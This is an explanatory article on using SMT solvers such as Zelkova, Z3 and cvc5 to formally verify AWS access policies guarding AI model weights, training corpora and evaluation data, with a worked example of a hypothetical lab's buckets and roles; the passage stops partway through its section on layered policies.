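# Formal verification of access policies that guard AI model weights, training data and evaluation data

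## What is guarded, who asks for it, and what a policy decides

An access policy is a set of rules that determines which requests to read, change or delete data a computer system will allow. Companies that train AI models keep the trained model, its training data and the tests used to evaluate it as files in cloud storage, and access policies limit which accounts can reach those files. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually by machine, that a system has a stated property. For access policies, the property is typically that no request from outside a given list succeeds. One program translates the policies into logical formulas, and a second, called a solver, searches for a request that breaks the property or proves that none exists.

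Formal verification is needed because access depends on the combined effect of policies set by different teams. One team attaches a policy to a storage location, another attaches one to a group of staff, and a third sets a limit for the whole company. Each policy can look sensible on its own, but a reviewer can't check by eye what they allow together for every person and program under every condition.

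### Three kinds of file

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. They are stored as ordinary, though very large, files. Assessors use HITRUST's security framework to examine organisations. Its requirement for deployed AI models lists file formats such as .pth and .gguf, and the assessor must confirm that the organisation restricts who can open and modify these files. A training corpus is the text, code, images or other material that the model learns from. Evaluation data consists of test questions and tasks, together with the answers or scripts used to score them.

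The harm from unauthorised access depends on the file and on whether the unauthorised party reads it or changes it. For weights, the main fear is that someone will read and copy them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, points out that a thief gets the result of training that reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the copy, the thief needs only the model's architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the weights, and some computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also avoids the restrictions and monitoring that the developer applies to its customers. Altering weights is a separate danger, and RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a newer, undated guide to security controls, lists degraded performance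 and targeted attacks among the possible results when someone steals or alters them.

For a training corpus, by contrast, write access is a greater risk than read access. Developers take much of the data from public sources or buy it from commercial vendors, as RAND noted, so a thief usually gains less by copying it, except for licensed and personal material. But someone who can add or change training examples can poison the data, shaping the behaviour of any model later trained on it. The damage then appears in the model's weights, possibly weeks later, and a review of who opened the weights will not find the cause.

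Both read and write access can compromise evaluation data. If a training job reads the test questions, the model may learn the answers, and its score then no longer measures ability. This can happen by accident, such as when an engineer points a job at the wrong directory. Anyone who can write to the answer key or the scoring script can change a model's score without changing the model. These problems matter most when a developer relies on the tests to decide whether a model is safe to release.

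### Principals that are not people

A principal is the person or thing that makes a request, and around AI models it is often not a person. The definition in RAND's *Access Controls*, a page of the same guide, includes individuals, devices, processes and other entities. Training jobs read the training data and write weights, sometimes for weeks. Evaluation jobs load the weights and the test questions. Researchers work in notebooks, which are documents that hold and run code, and the server that runs a notebook has its own permissions. Backup services copy whatever their permissions allow. An AI agent, a program in which a model picks the next command to run, acts with whichever credentials its operator gave it.

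A policy review that checks only the staff list will miss the access held by automated jobs. A training job with permission to read the test questions will read them if one line of its configuration points to them, and no colleague will have a chance to question it first. Anyone who controls a job's code can also, in practice, use its permissions, so an employee who may not open the weights but may edit the script of a job that does can reach them through that job.

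Even a careful policy on a model's original weights does not protect a copy, which falls under whatever policy governs the place where it is stored. RAND listed 38 routes by which an attacker might get to a model's weights, and one of them is through an extra, less secure copy, such as a backup, a researcher's local version, or a checkpoint (a snapshot saved during training) that nobody deleted. Precedents for this route include Uber, where attackers exploited database backups that the company kept in a less secure environment.

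### RAND's recommendations on access

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. The report defines five security levels by the kind of attack each should stop, from amateur attempts at SL1 to top-priority operations by the most capable states at SL5.

At SL1, the access measures give each user only the privileges their work requires, based on a few predefined roles, and a log records which account opened the weights and when. At SL2, the weights are stored only on servers, never on laptops. The recommendation closest to policy verification is also at SL2. The security team keeps a record of who and what can access each resource, explicitly including services and processes as well as staff and their devices, and frequently withdraws permissions that nobody needs any more.

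SL3, the level meant to hold against insiders, has much stricter rules. Weights are stored in a small number of centrally managed locations, no outside service can access them, and nobody has permanent access. Even authorised staff cannot read the files directly and must work through interfaces that make copying hard. RAND also proposed limiting how many people have each kind of access, with caps of 100 for running arbitrary code against the weights with limited output, 50 for working with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 for making copies. The rules also include two-person approval for changes to sensitive code and limits on outbound transfer.

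The experts disagreed about capping the number of people with access to weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless that number drops, for instance to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. But a company can list 20 people with access and still overlook a backup service that has permission to copy the bucket that holds the weights. To confirm that only those 20 have access, someone has to work out what the policies grant to programs as well as to staff.

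Errors in working out what a policy permits are common enough to count as an attack route. RAND included incorrect configuration in its list of 38 attack routes and gave several cases. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including backups of employees' workstations and more than 30,000 internal messages, because an access token for its Azure cloud gave access to more data than intended. Over 11 percent of the more than 20,000 data breaches on public record in the United States involved an organisation accidentally disclosing the information itself.

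Given those cases, it is a little surprising that formal verification appears only once in the benchmarks, at SL5, and applies only to hardware. Components critical to the security of the weights should have formally verified designs. For policies, the benchmarks rely on monitoring, reviews, enforcement through code instead of instructions to staff, and red-teaming, in which hired attackers test the defences.

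RAND's newer guide similarly recommends role-based and privilege-based restrictions on weights, a central inventory of the models in production, backups in secure locations, and hashes and digital signatures that reveal whether someone has altered a file. Its page on access control repeats the advice of the Open Web Application Security Project, which publishes guidance for software developers, to deny access by default, grant the least privilege necessary, check permissions on every request, and write unit and integration tests for the authorization logic. Those tests are useful, but they try only requests that somebody thought of, and the grants that cause trouble tend to be unanticipated.

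Storage policies cannot protect everything a laboratory wants to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the five levels to the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, and found 44 routes by which these can leak. A developer can centralise weights on guarded servers, but this knowledge is spread over code, documents, chat channels and people's memories, and people can pass it on in conversation. Restricting access to the weights helps, since they can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, but a proof about who can read the weights does not establish who knows how to train the next model.

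Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the laboratories follow these recommendations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. Two years earlier, RAND looked at the voluntary frameworks that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use to match safeguards to a model's risk, and observed that these did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures.

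### Requests, policies and the default answer

Cloud providers differ more in the terms they use for access control than in how it works. The terms here are those of Amazon Web Services (AWS), because much of the published work on policy verification is about AWS policies.

A request consists of a principal, an action, a resource and the attributes sent with them, such as the network address the request came from or the tags on a file. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* divides the handling of a request into three steps. AWS first authenticates the principal, although a few services, including its main storage service, accept some requests from anonymous users. It then processes the information in the request to determine which policies apply. Finally, a program called the authorization engine reads the applicable policies and allows or denies the request.

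A policy is a set of allow and deny statements. An identity policy is attached to a principal and states what that principal may do. A resource policy is attached to a resource, such as a storage bucket, and states who may use it. Larger organisations add further layers that cap what these two kinds of policy can grant.

The engine refuses any request that no statement allows, a rule called default deny. Deny also overrides allow, so one matching deny statement overrides any number of matching allows. AWS (2025) records one exception to default deny, the root user of an account, who starts with full access. Anyone who checks only what the policies grant therefore has to deal with root users separately.

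### A small example

A hypothetical AI developer has two AWS accounts, which are containers for principals and resources. Account 111, where the work happens, has three roles (a role is an identity that a person or program can take on): Trainer for training jobs, EvalRunner for evaluation jobs, and Notebook for researchers' interactive code. Account 222 has three storage buckets, named weights, corpus and evals, and one role, Backup. The developer intends to allow only the following access.

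| Role | Account | weights | corpus | evals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | 111 | read, write | read | none |
| EvalRunner | 111 | read | none | read |
| Notebook | 111 | none | read | none |
| Backup | 222 | none | none | none |

Four roles, three buckets and two actions (read and write) give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible requests. The owner intends to allow six of them and wants the engine to refuse the other 18. Trainer may not read evals, because that would contaminate the test results. None of the four roles may write to corpus or evals. Backup's row is empty because the owner does not intend it to have any access to these buckets. However, it is in the same account as the buckets, so a loosely worded grant to everyone in account 222 would give it access.

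Ignoring other policies for now, suppose the resource policy on the weights bucket has two statements. The first allows any role in account 111 to read the bucket. The second denies Notebook every action on it. When EvalRunner asks to read, only the allow matches, so the request succeeds. When Notebook asks to read, both statements match, and the request fails because a deny overrides an allow.

When Trainer requests permission to write its new weights, neither statement matches, so the default deny blocks the request even though the owner intends to allow it. The training job crashes, and whoever runs it will tell the owner the same day. If somebody had left out the deny on Notebook instead, nothing would have crashed, because every intended read would still have worked, but Notebook would also have been able to read the weights. Errors that grant too much access produce no complaints, so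 somebody has to look for them.

### Satisfiability

A solver does this looking. Take the faulty version of the policy, with the allow statement and no deny, and write down what it would mean for the policy to let the wrong role read the weights:

```
account = 111  ∧  action = read  ∧  bucket = weights
∧  role ≠ Trainer  ∧  role ≠ EvalRunner
```

The symbol ∧ means "and". The first line is the condition under which the statement allows a request. The second limits the search to roles the owner did not mean to admit. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its variables makes it true. This one is satisfiable because role = Notebook makes it true. The solver returns that choice as a counterexample, a concrete request that breaks the property. Notebook is an unintended principal, one with access the owner did not mean to give.

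Restoring the missing deny adds the condition role ≠ Notebook to the formula. Account 111 has only three roles, and the formula now excludes all of them, so it is unsatisfiable, meaning no choice of values can make it true. This proves that no bad request exists for this policy and this property, whereas a test would have shown only that the requests tried were refused.

The proof depends on the words "only three roles". Without this fact, a solver treats the role as free text and may well return a role named "a", which nobody has created. That result is valid because the allow statement admits any role in account 111, including one that a new colleague creates next week. The owner has to decide whether to model roles that don't exist yet, since the solver cannot make that choice.

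Basic satisfiability problems use only variables that are true or false, but policies also contain names with wildcards, numeric limits, dates and ranges of network addresses. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver handles these with theories, which are sets of rules for reasoning about strings, numbers, bit patterns and similar data. A formula can then directly include conditions such as a name beginning with "eval" or an address lying within the office network.

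A person could check the 24 requests in the table with a spreadsheet in an afternoon, without a solver. But real policy statements often have conditions, and each attribute they depend on multiplies the number of possible requests. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, and so about 4.3 billion possible values. If the policies also depend on the address, the 24 requests become about 103 billion, and a single free-text tag makes them too many to list. A solver avoids checking requests one at a time by treating the address as a single 32-bit unknown and working out which constraints on it can hold together.

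Researchers and companies have been building on this for some years. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) surveys earlier work, including Zelkova, a tool that encodes policies as SMT formulas and can also check whether one policy permits everything another does. The survey also covers methods for measuring how permissive a policy is, and another tool that analyses several types of AWS policy together.

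The published case closest to guarding weights comes from Stedi, a software company. In *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023) describe a system that their company built in-house on Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft. Stedi stores customer data and wants to be able to prove that none of its own accounts or identities can ever read it. Proving that no role outside a short list can ever read a model's weights is the same kind of problem.

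No AI laboratory is known to have published a comparable account, but that is weak evidence about what the laboratories do. RAND acknowledged that AI organisations have much information about their security that they cannot responsibly share, and a laboratory that uses a solver to check the access policies on its weights may see no reason to announce it.

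## How a single policy becomes a formula

Amazon built Zelkova to analyse AWS policies. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues published its method in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018), and other tools have since copied it. Zelkova translates a policy and a question about it into one formula, then passes the formula to several SMT solvers. This is easier than verifying ordinary software because the policy language has no loops and no memory that changes while the engine evaluates a request, so every rule can be translated directly into the formula.

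### From statements to a formula

Each allow or deny statement in an AWS policy lists principals, actions and resources, and may also have conditions. Zelkova describes a request with three text variables, p for the principal, a for the action and r for the resource, and adds a variable for each attribute that the conditions mention. The statement becomes a constraint on those variables:

```
S  =  (p matches a listed principal)
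   ∧  (a matches a listed action)
   ∧  (r matches a listed resource)
   ∧  (every condition holds)
```

A statement covers a request only if the request satisfies all four lines, but within a list one match is enough. Adding a name to a list therefore makes the statement cover more requests, and adding a condition makes it cover fewer. A deny statement blocks the requests it covers, so someone who adds a condition to one, perhaps thinking this makes it more secure, lets more requests through.

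*CloudFix* (2025), a paper on repairing policies with language models, notes that identity policies leave out the list of principals. The principal in such a policy is the identity it is attached to.

The formula for a whole policy combines its statements. Here A₁, A₂ and so on are the allow statements, D₁, D₂ and so on are the deny statements, ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

```
policy  =  (A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …)  ∧  ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)
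```

The formula is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. The left half expresses default deny, and the right half makes a deny override any allow. The order of the policy's statements makes no difference.

### Wildcards

Most of the difficulty is in defining "matches", because AWS policies can contain wildcards. An asterisk stands for any string of characters, including an empty one, and a question mark stands for exactly one character. A policy that covers weights/* therefore covers every file in the weights bucket, including weights/frontier-7 and any files in subfolders.

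Solvers have built-in operations for testing how a string begins, how it ends and what it contains. Zelkova uses these operations for patterns with one or two asterisks. For all other patterns, it falls back on regular expressions, which are a richer notation.

| Pattern in the policy | Constraint on r |
|---|---|
| weights/* | begins with "weights/" |
| weights/\*frontier-\* | begins with "weights/" and contains "frontier-" |
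| weights/*/frontier-7 | begins with "weights/", ends with "/frontier-7", and is not "weights/frontier-7" |
| weights/frontier-? | matches a regular expression: "weights/frontier-" and then any one character |

Without the extra clause in the third row, the formula would match the name weights/frontier-7 when the authorization engine would not. The name begins with "weights/" and ends with "/frontier-7", but it uses the same slash for both, and the pattern requires two. Backes and colleagues give the same correction for the pattern ab\*bc, where the string abc has the right beginning and end but does not match.

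When a pattern has three or more asterisks, testing how a name begins and what it contains no longer captures the order of the parts. For example, weights/old/step-3/run-2 passes these tests for the pattern weights/\*/run-\*/step-\* because it begins with "weights/" and contains both "/run-" and "/step-", even though they are in the wrong order. A regular expression captures the order but gives the solver a harder problem. Question marks also need regular expressions, and they are risky because each matches only one character, so a deny on weights/frontier-? would miss a tenth model named frontier-10.

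Zelkova also has to handle letter case, because some AWS comparisons distinguish upper from lower case and others don't. If a policy uses only case-insensitive comparisons on an attribute, Zelkova converts the policy's text to lower case. If the policy uses both kinds, that conversion would make the case-sensitive comparisons wrong, so for the case-insensitive ones Zelkova writes a regular expression that accepts either case for each letter.

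### Network addresses and missing attributes

A policy can limit access to a range of network addresses. The notation 11.22.33.0/24 means every address that shares its first 24 bits, out of 32, with 11.22.33.0. Zelkova represents the address in the request as a variable, ip, and sets the last eight bits to zero before comparing:

```
(ip & 0xFFFFFF00)  =  0x0B162100
```

The right-hand side is 11.22.33.0 written in base 16, and & keeps only the bits that are 1 in both numbers. This equation covers 256 addresses. The wider range 11.22.0.0/16 fixes only the first 16 bits and covers 65,536. A solver can prove that every address in the narrower range is also in the wider one without listing any of them.

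Counting IP addresses is harder than comparing ranges. In *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (2024), D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues explain that Zelkova tests whether a policy is public partly by checking whether it admits more than a set number of addresses. They found this check difficult to express in a form that all of Zelkova's solvers support.

Requests also differ in which attributes they carry. A condition may require a certain private network, and a request may arrive with no network attribute at all. For each attribute, Zelkova therefore has a separate true-or-false variable that records whether the request includes it. An ordinary equality condition requires the attribute to be there and to have the right value:

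```
networkExists  ∧  network = "lab-net"
```

AWS also offers versions of its conditions that end in "IfExists". These check the value only when the attribute is present, and the symbol ⇒, "implies", expresses that:

```
networkExists  ⇒  network = "lab-net"
```

An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so a request with no network attribute satisfies this condition. An owner who puts the condition in an allow statement for the weights may believe that it restricts reading to the laboratory's network, but it won't stop a request without that attribute.

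Backes and colleagues describe a similar trap in Amazon's message queues. Two policies allow any principal to send a message if it comes from a named source. The only difference is that one puts "ForAllValues:" before the comparison. That prefix has the same meaning as the implication above, so anybody can send a message to that policy's queue by leaving out the source attribute. Zelkova's built-in check correctly reports that queue as open to the world and the other as closed.

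Earlier methods of policy analysis mostly ignored absent attributes. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016) reports only one known exception.

### Comparing two policies

Zelkova's basic operation compares two policies. Policy X is no more permissive than policy Y if Y allows every request that X allows. In symbols, X ⇒ Y holds for every possible request.

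Solvers look for a case that makes a formula true, so Zelkova turns the question round. The implication fails only for a request that X allows and Y does not. The solver therefore searches for a request that satisfies

```
X  ∧  ¬Y
```

If the formula is unsatisfiable, X is less or equally permissive than Y. Otherwise the solver finds a counterexample. Checking in both directions gives four possible results:

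| X ∧ ¬Y | Y ∧ ¬X | Result |
|---|---|---|
| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | X and Y are equivalent |
| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | X is less permissive |
| satisfiable | unsatisfiable | X is more permissive |
| satisfiable | satisfiable | neither includes the other |

There is also a fifth answer, "unknown", for when the solvers run out of time or the policy uses something that Zelkova can't translate.

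The 2018 paper illustrates the comparison with a university course. One policy lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. A second policy lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. The second policy is more permissive, though it looks like a shorter way of writing the first. It allows everything the first allows, and it also lets anyone who is neither a student nor a teaching assistant read the answers, because the deny applies only to students.

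An owner can use the same operation to check a property. They write a second policy, called a reference policy, that allows the most access they would accept, then check whether the real policy is less or equally permissive. Because the property is itself a policy, the owner doesn't have to learn a separate logical notation.

### A file that the deny pattern misses

Suppose the researchers in the invented company ask to load some of its small, older models in their notebooks. The owner's table gives Notebook no access to the weights bucket, so this would be an exception. Somebody drafts a policy with two statements:

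- allow Notebook to read weights/*
- deny Notebook reading weights/frontier-*

The owner will accept the exception only if Notebook can't read any frontier model, and so writes a reference policy that allows everything except Notebook reading a file in weights whose name contains "frontier-". With the draft as X and the reference policy as Y, the formula X ∧ ¬Y simplifies to this:

```
p = Notebook  ∧  a = read
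∧  r begins with "weights/"
∧  ¬(r begins with "weights/frontier-")
∧  r contains "frontier-"
```

The allow statement supplies the first two lines and the deny supplies the third. The last line comes from the reference policy. The solver returns

```
r = weights/tmp/frontier-7
```

This name begins with "weights/", so the allow matches. It does not begin with "weights/frontier-", because "tmp/" comes between the two parts, so the deny does not match. It also contains "frontier-". If the training job saves its checkpoints in a tmp folder, Notebook can read the newest model while it is still in training.

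A solver can return any string that fits the formula, so it may equally well return `weights/xfrontier-`, a name nobody would choose. The owner then has to infer the general fault from the odd name. In 2018 Zelkova returned only the verdict, and Backes and colleagues listed returning a concrete request as future work.

The owner can repair the draft by changing the deny pattern to weights/\*frontier-\*. The third line of the formula then requires r not to contain "frontier-", and the fourth requires r to contain it. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, so the repaired draft meets the owner's requirement.

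Ordinary testing could easily miss this fault. A careful engineer might try weights/frontier-7, which the engine denies, and weights/small-2, which it allows, and both results are what the owner wants. The engineer would find the fault only by trying a frontier model in a subfolder, and anyone who thinks of that case has already found the fault. AWS's IAM Policy Simulator tests individual requests in this way, so it also depends on the engineer thinking of the right request.

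A more thorough engineer could list every file now in the bucket and test each one. This would find the fault if a checkpoint was in the tmp folder that day. But if the test runs on Friday and the next training run starts on Monday, the folder may be empty.

Searching the policy's text for wildcards doesn't help much either. A script that flags every asterisk will flag both the faulty draft and the repaired one, which has more asterisks. A script that accepts a broad allow accompanied by a deny will pass both. Some AWS customers had written checks like these before Zelkova existed. Backes and colleagues call them helpful but unsound, meaning they can pass a policy that has the fault they look for.

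### Running time in theory and in practice

Wildcards can make these questions extremely hard. Backes and colleagues note that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the string constraints contain asterisks and question marks. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, and no known algorithm solves all cases of one in a reasonable time.

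A program can check a name against a pattern by reading the name one character at a time and tracking its position in the pattern. A pattern of ten characters has about ten positions. To find a name that matches 20 such patterns at once, the program has to track its position in all of them, and there can be as many as 10²⁰ combinations of positions. Memory is not a problem, because storing one combination takes only 20 small numbers. But the search can be slow, because in the worst case the program may have to go through a huge share of the combinations before it can rule out a match.

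There is probably no clever way around this, because policies can describe computations. A long enough name can record, in order, the contents of a computer's memory after each step of a calculation. Deny patterns can then exclude every name in which a step doesn't follow correctly from the one before, using question marks to span the distance between a memory cell and the same cell one step later, so that only names recording a correct calculation get past all the denies. A program that could quickly answer every policy question could therefore also quickly predict how any calculation with limited memory will end, which computer scientists generally believe is impossible.

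Zelkova answered 99% of one million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policy and build the formula. The questions included built-in checks and comparisons between policies, so the figure reflects performance on what AWS and its customers were asking in 2018. It is weak evidence of how the tool would handle deliberately awkward patterns.

The slowest 1% of questions still mattered because Zelkova was handling between a few million and tens of millions of questions a day. At ten million a day, 1% is 100,000 questions.

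The same paper reports that Z3 and CVC4, two of the best solvers of the time, could not determine whether any string matches ab\*b\*b\*b but not a\*b\*b\*b. A person can see that none does, since the first pattern requires everything in the second and one more b. The two solvers were built for harder problems, in which several unknown strings are joined together, and their general methods sometimes do badly on plain pattern matching. Amazon therefore added its own solver, Z3Automata, which converts patterns into the place-keeping programs described above. Zelkova runs all three solvers at once and uses whichever answer comes first.

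Z3Automata was rarely needed. It was the fastest solver 525 times in a sample of one million satisfiable checks, and never in a sample of one million unsatisfiable ones. Backes and colleagues explain that when a check is unsatisfiable, the contradiction has always, in their experience, been among the simple string constraints, so a solver can stop before it reaches the hard ones. The counterexample in a satisfiable check has to satisfy every constraint, including the hard ones.

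### Timeouts in later work

Four years later, Rungta (2022) reported a wider range of times in *A billion SMT queries a day*, from a couple of hundred milliseconds to tens of seconds, and said that two questions with small differences in wording could take very different times. Zelkova had not necessarily become slower, since Rungta gave a range and the 2018 figure covered the fastest 99%.

Rungta also described how AWS handles timeouts in a setting that blocks public access to storage buckets. The setting relies on Zelkova to determine whether a bucket's policy is public. If the solvers don't finish in time, the setting treats the bucket as public and locks it. This is safe for secrecy but also shuts out people who should have access. If a laboratory guarded its weights this way, a timeout could stop a training job even though nobody had changed the policy. Counting a timeout as a pass would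 be much worse, because the owner would believe a solver had proved the policy safe when none had.

Because of this, Amazon can't simply install the newest solver. When it tried to replace CVC4 with its successor, cvc5, it compared the two on about 15,000 questions, with a limit of 30 seconds per question. cvc5 answered some questions that CVC4 couldn't, but timed out on others that CVC4 could answer. One cause was a disabled simplification rule in cvc5. Even after cvc5's developers restored the rule, CVC4 was twice as fast on many easy questions, and Amazon decided to run both.

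*How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, an Amazon article republished by Northwest Quantum Nexus, reports that the solver cvc5 now handles about a billion calls a day across AWS, for access policies and other purposes. Clark Barrett, the Stanford professor whose group develops cvc5, says in the article that a change to the code makes the solver do better 80% of the time and worse 20% of the time.

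Researchers outside Amazon have also found that solver performance is uneven. *CloudSec* (Stubbs, Padhy and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source tool for checking policies on Tapis, a University of Texas platform where thousands of scientists store and share data. The tool uses the same formula as Zelkova, which requires that at least one allow matches and no deny does, and can pass it to either Z3 or cvc5. Z3 never finished checking whether everything that matches /sys1\* also matches /\*, which is obviously true, but cvc5 proved it. On another small problem, which compared a set of three policies with a set of two, Z3 found the proof and cvc5 hung.

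In tests that compared up to 1,000 policies with exact names against as many with wildcards, Z3 was often at least ten times as fast as cvc5 at the proof step. With fixed lists of values and a single wildcard policy, cvc5 took roughly 90% less time overall than Z3. CloudSec's encoding may partly explain the failure on /sys1\*, since Zelkova would turn both patterns into simple prefix tests. Either way, the results support running more than one solver.

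*OSTRICH2* (Hague, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a string solver with completeness guarantees for large families of problems, meaning that it will solve those correctly if given enough time. It runs three methods one after another, each with a share of the time limit, for instance 20 seconds out of 60. In principle, policy questions can already be answered, because an algorithm can always answer questions about regular expressions alone. Better solvers can answer many of them faster, but some may still take very long in the worst case.

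Policy authors can also make the string part of each question easier to solve. If the owner of the weights bucket uses only patterns with a single asterisk at the end, that part only involves checking how a name begins. A deny such as weights/\*frontier-\* is a little harder, and patterns with three or more asterisks are best avoided.

### Whether simpler checks would do

Some practitioners doubt that this degree of formality is worthwhile. Kaushik, a student researcher at UCLA who also worked at a security start-up, gave the talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec in 2022. Kaushik's team had tried the method by building a simplified version of Zelkova from the 2018 paper. Kaushik argued that Zelkova's formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space", but still encouraged the audience to adopt such tools.

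Amazon's own figures partly support the objection. If unsatisfiable results always come from simple constraints, and the specialised solver is the fastest on about one satisfiable check in 2,000, then most questions about real policies are easy, and a much simpler program could probably answer them. Many serious mistakes are also crude. A policy that lets anyone on the internet read a bucket usually does so in one line that a text search will find.

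The frontier example is harder to dismiss. Its only wildcards are two asterisks, each at the end of a name, yet neither a sensible set of test requests nor a search for wildcards exposes the fault. Finding it requires reasoning about all possible names at once, though not necessarily with an SMT solver. For patterns that only specify how a name begins, a programmer could write a correct comparison in an afternoon.

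The program gets harder to write when policies use more of the language. It must handle combinations of address ranges, letter case, and conditions that are true when an attribute is missing, as in the message queue that was open to everyone. The programmer ends up writing a small solver that has had far less testing than Z3 or cvc5. Those have bugs too, but Winterer and Su (2024) report that the solvers' developers have fixed hundreds of correctness and performance bugs found by automated testing.

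Jones, a consultant at the security company WithSecure, was one of the presenters of IAMSpy at the same conference. The tool uses an SMT solver to prove whether a given identity can perform a given action on a given resource.

The effort formal checks require is a weaker argument against them than it was in 2022, when some AWS customers could not use Zelkova directly. Amazon Science's *Custom policy checks help democratize automated reasoning* describes a service that lets customers name critical permissions and uses Zelkova to check, before a new policy takes effect, that it doesn't grant them. In July 2024 AWS added a check for public access.

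CloudSec can be used for systems outside AWS and requires no knowledge of solvers. Describing Tapis policies in it took fewer than 20 lines of Python. Its developers generated more than 3,000 policies from the permissions of one project's users and proved that only people in one administrative role could read or write files in a protected directory. A laboratory would want to prove much the same about its model weights. An earlier version of the *CloudSec* paper (Stubbs, Padhy and colleagues, 2023) used AI development as an example, with rules such as allowing data scientists to use training datasets but not code, and allowing project managers to see test results but not training data.

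The objection is reasonable for data whose exposure would be a nuisance, but much weaker for model weights. One overlooked grant of read access is enough to lose the weights, and the owner cannot recall a copy. The check also usually takes less than a second.

The talk's better point is that verification is only as strong as the specification. The repaired draft provably denies Notebook access to every file in the bucket with "frontier-" in its name. But if the training job saves a frontier model as weights/tmp/final.pth, Notebook can read the file and the proof still holds. A solver can't detect this problem, because the reference policy identifies the models only by file name. The owner of the example bucket would do better to turn down the exception, copy the small models to a separate bucket, and deny Notebook everything in weights, as the original table does.

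## How layers of policy combine into one decision

The authorization engine decides who can read the weights by combining the policy on the weights bucket with the policies on the role that makes the request, the key that encrypts the files, and the accounts involved. Even a correct bucket policy therefore doesn't determine access by itself. Access sometimes requires one grant and sometimes two, and some layers can only take access away. An effective permission is a request that the engine allows after applying every layer. To list the effective permissions, an owner has to combine the layers exactly as the engine does.

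### What each layer can do

Seven kinds of AWS policy matter for the example.

| Layer | What it applies to | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | a role or user | grant or deny |
| Resource policy | a resource, such as a bucket | grant or deny |
| Permissions boundary | a role or user | limit |
| Session policy | one period of use of a role | limit |
| Service control policy | all principals in an account | limit |
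| Resource control policy | all resources in an account | limit |
| Key policy | an encryption key | grant or deny use of the key |

A permissions boundary limits what a role's identity policies can give it. If Notebook's identity policy allows it to read everything and its boundary allows it to read only corpus, Notebook can read only corpus. AWS describes the result as the intersection of the two policies. Removing a boundary can therefore widen a role's access even though nobody has granted the role anything new.

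A session policy does the same for a shorter time. When a program asks AWS for temporary credentials to take on a role, it can include a session policy in the request. A job that runs as Trainer but only needs to read the weights could use a session policy to give up its permission to write them.

A company can group its AWS accounts into an organisation and use the two control policies as guardrails, which are limits that no single account can exceed. A service control policy limits what an account's principals can do, wherever the resource is, while a resource control policy limits access to the account's resources by principals anywhere. Neither policy grants access. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, a request must pass the guardrails and also have a grant from an identity or resource policy.

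AWS's *RCP evaluation* explains that when a company turns on resource control policies, AWS attaches an allow-all policy to every level of the organisation, and nobody can detach it. The company can therefore tighten this layer only by adding deny statements. Resource control policies don't apply to resources in the organisation's management account, so they would not protect model weights kept there.

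### When the role and the bucket share an account

If no applicable policy denies the request, the engine checks whether any policy allows it. Within one account, the request succeeds if either the identity policy or the resource policy allows it, even if the other does not, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account*.

For a role, and as long as no deny matches, the rule is:

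```
allowed  =  (I ∨ R)  ∧  B  ∧  S  ∧  G
```

I is true if the identity policy allows the request, and R is true if the resource policy allows it for that role. B, S and G stand for the boundary, the session policy and the guardrails, and each is true if that layer allows the request or is absent.

Because of the "or" in this formula, a role can read a bucket through an identity policy even if the bucket policy allows only EvalRunner, as long as the role is in the same account and nothing denies the request. People can mistake such a bucket policy for a complete list of who may read the bucket.

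The rule also has exceptions that depend on how the resource policy identifies the principal. Suppose the owner gives Backup a permissions boundary that leaves out the evals bucket. If the bucket policy lists Backup as a principal, the boundary still blocks the read. If the policy instead allows everyone, on the condition that the requester is Backup, AWS does not apply the boundary's limit to that permission, so Backup can read evals, even though most reviewers would take the two policies to mean the same thing.

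The condition also means that if someone deletes Backup and later creates a new role with the same name, the new role gets the old one's permission. This happens because AWS compares the role's name in such a condition, not its internal identifier.

### When they are in different accounts

A request from a role in account 111 to a bucket in account 222 needs a grant from both sides. According to AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*, AWS evaluates the request twice. In the role's account, it checks the identity policy and anything that limits it. In the bucket's account, it checks the bucket policy and anything that limits that. The request succeeds only if both evaluations allow it:

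```
allowed  =  I  ∧  R  ∧  B  ∧  S  ∧  G
```

The bucket policy can supply its half by naming either a role, such as Trainer, or the whole of account 111. Naming the account is a form of delegation. It gives no role access by itself, but lets the account's administrators pass the access on through identity policies. They cannot pass on more than the account received, so if the bucket policy gives account 111 only read access, no identity policy in that account can add write access.

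With delegation, the bucket's owner doesn't need to know which roles exist in the other account, but also no longer decides which of those roles get access. This is easy to miss because one way to name account 111 in a policy ends in the word "root", which looks like a reference to the account's root user alone. AWS confirms that this form delegates to the entire account.

An asterisk as the principal is even broader. It allows access by every role in the bucket's own account, without any further permission, and by anonymous requests from the internet.

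### The example's policies

Suppose nobody in the invented company ever added a deny for Notebook to the weights bucket. The bucket policies, all in account 222, are:

- weights: allow account 111 to read, and allow Trainer to write
- corpus: allow account 111 to read
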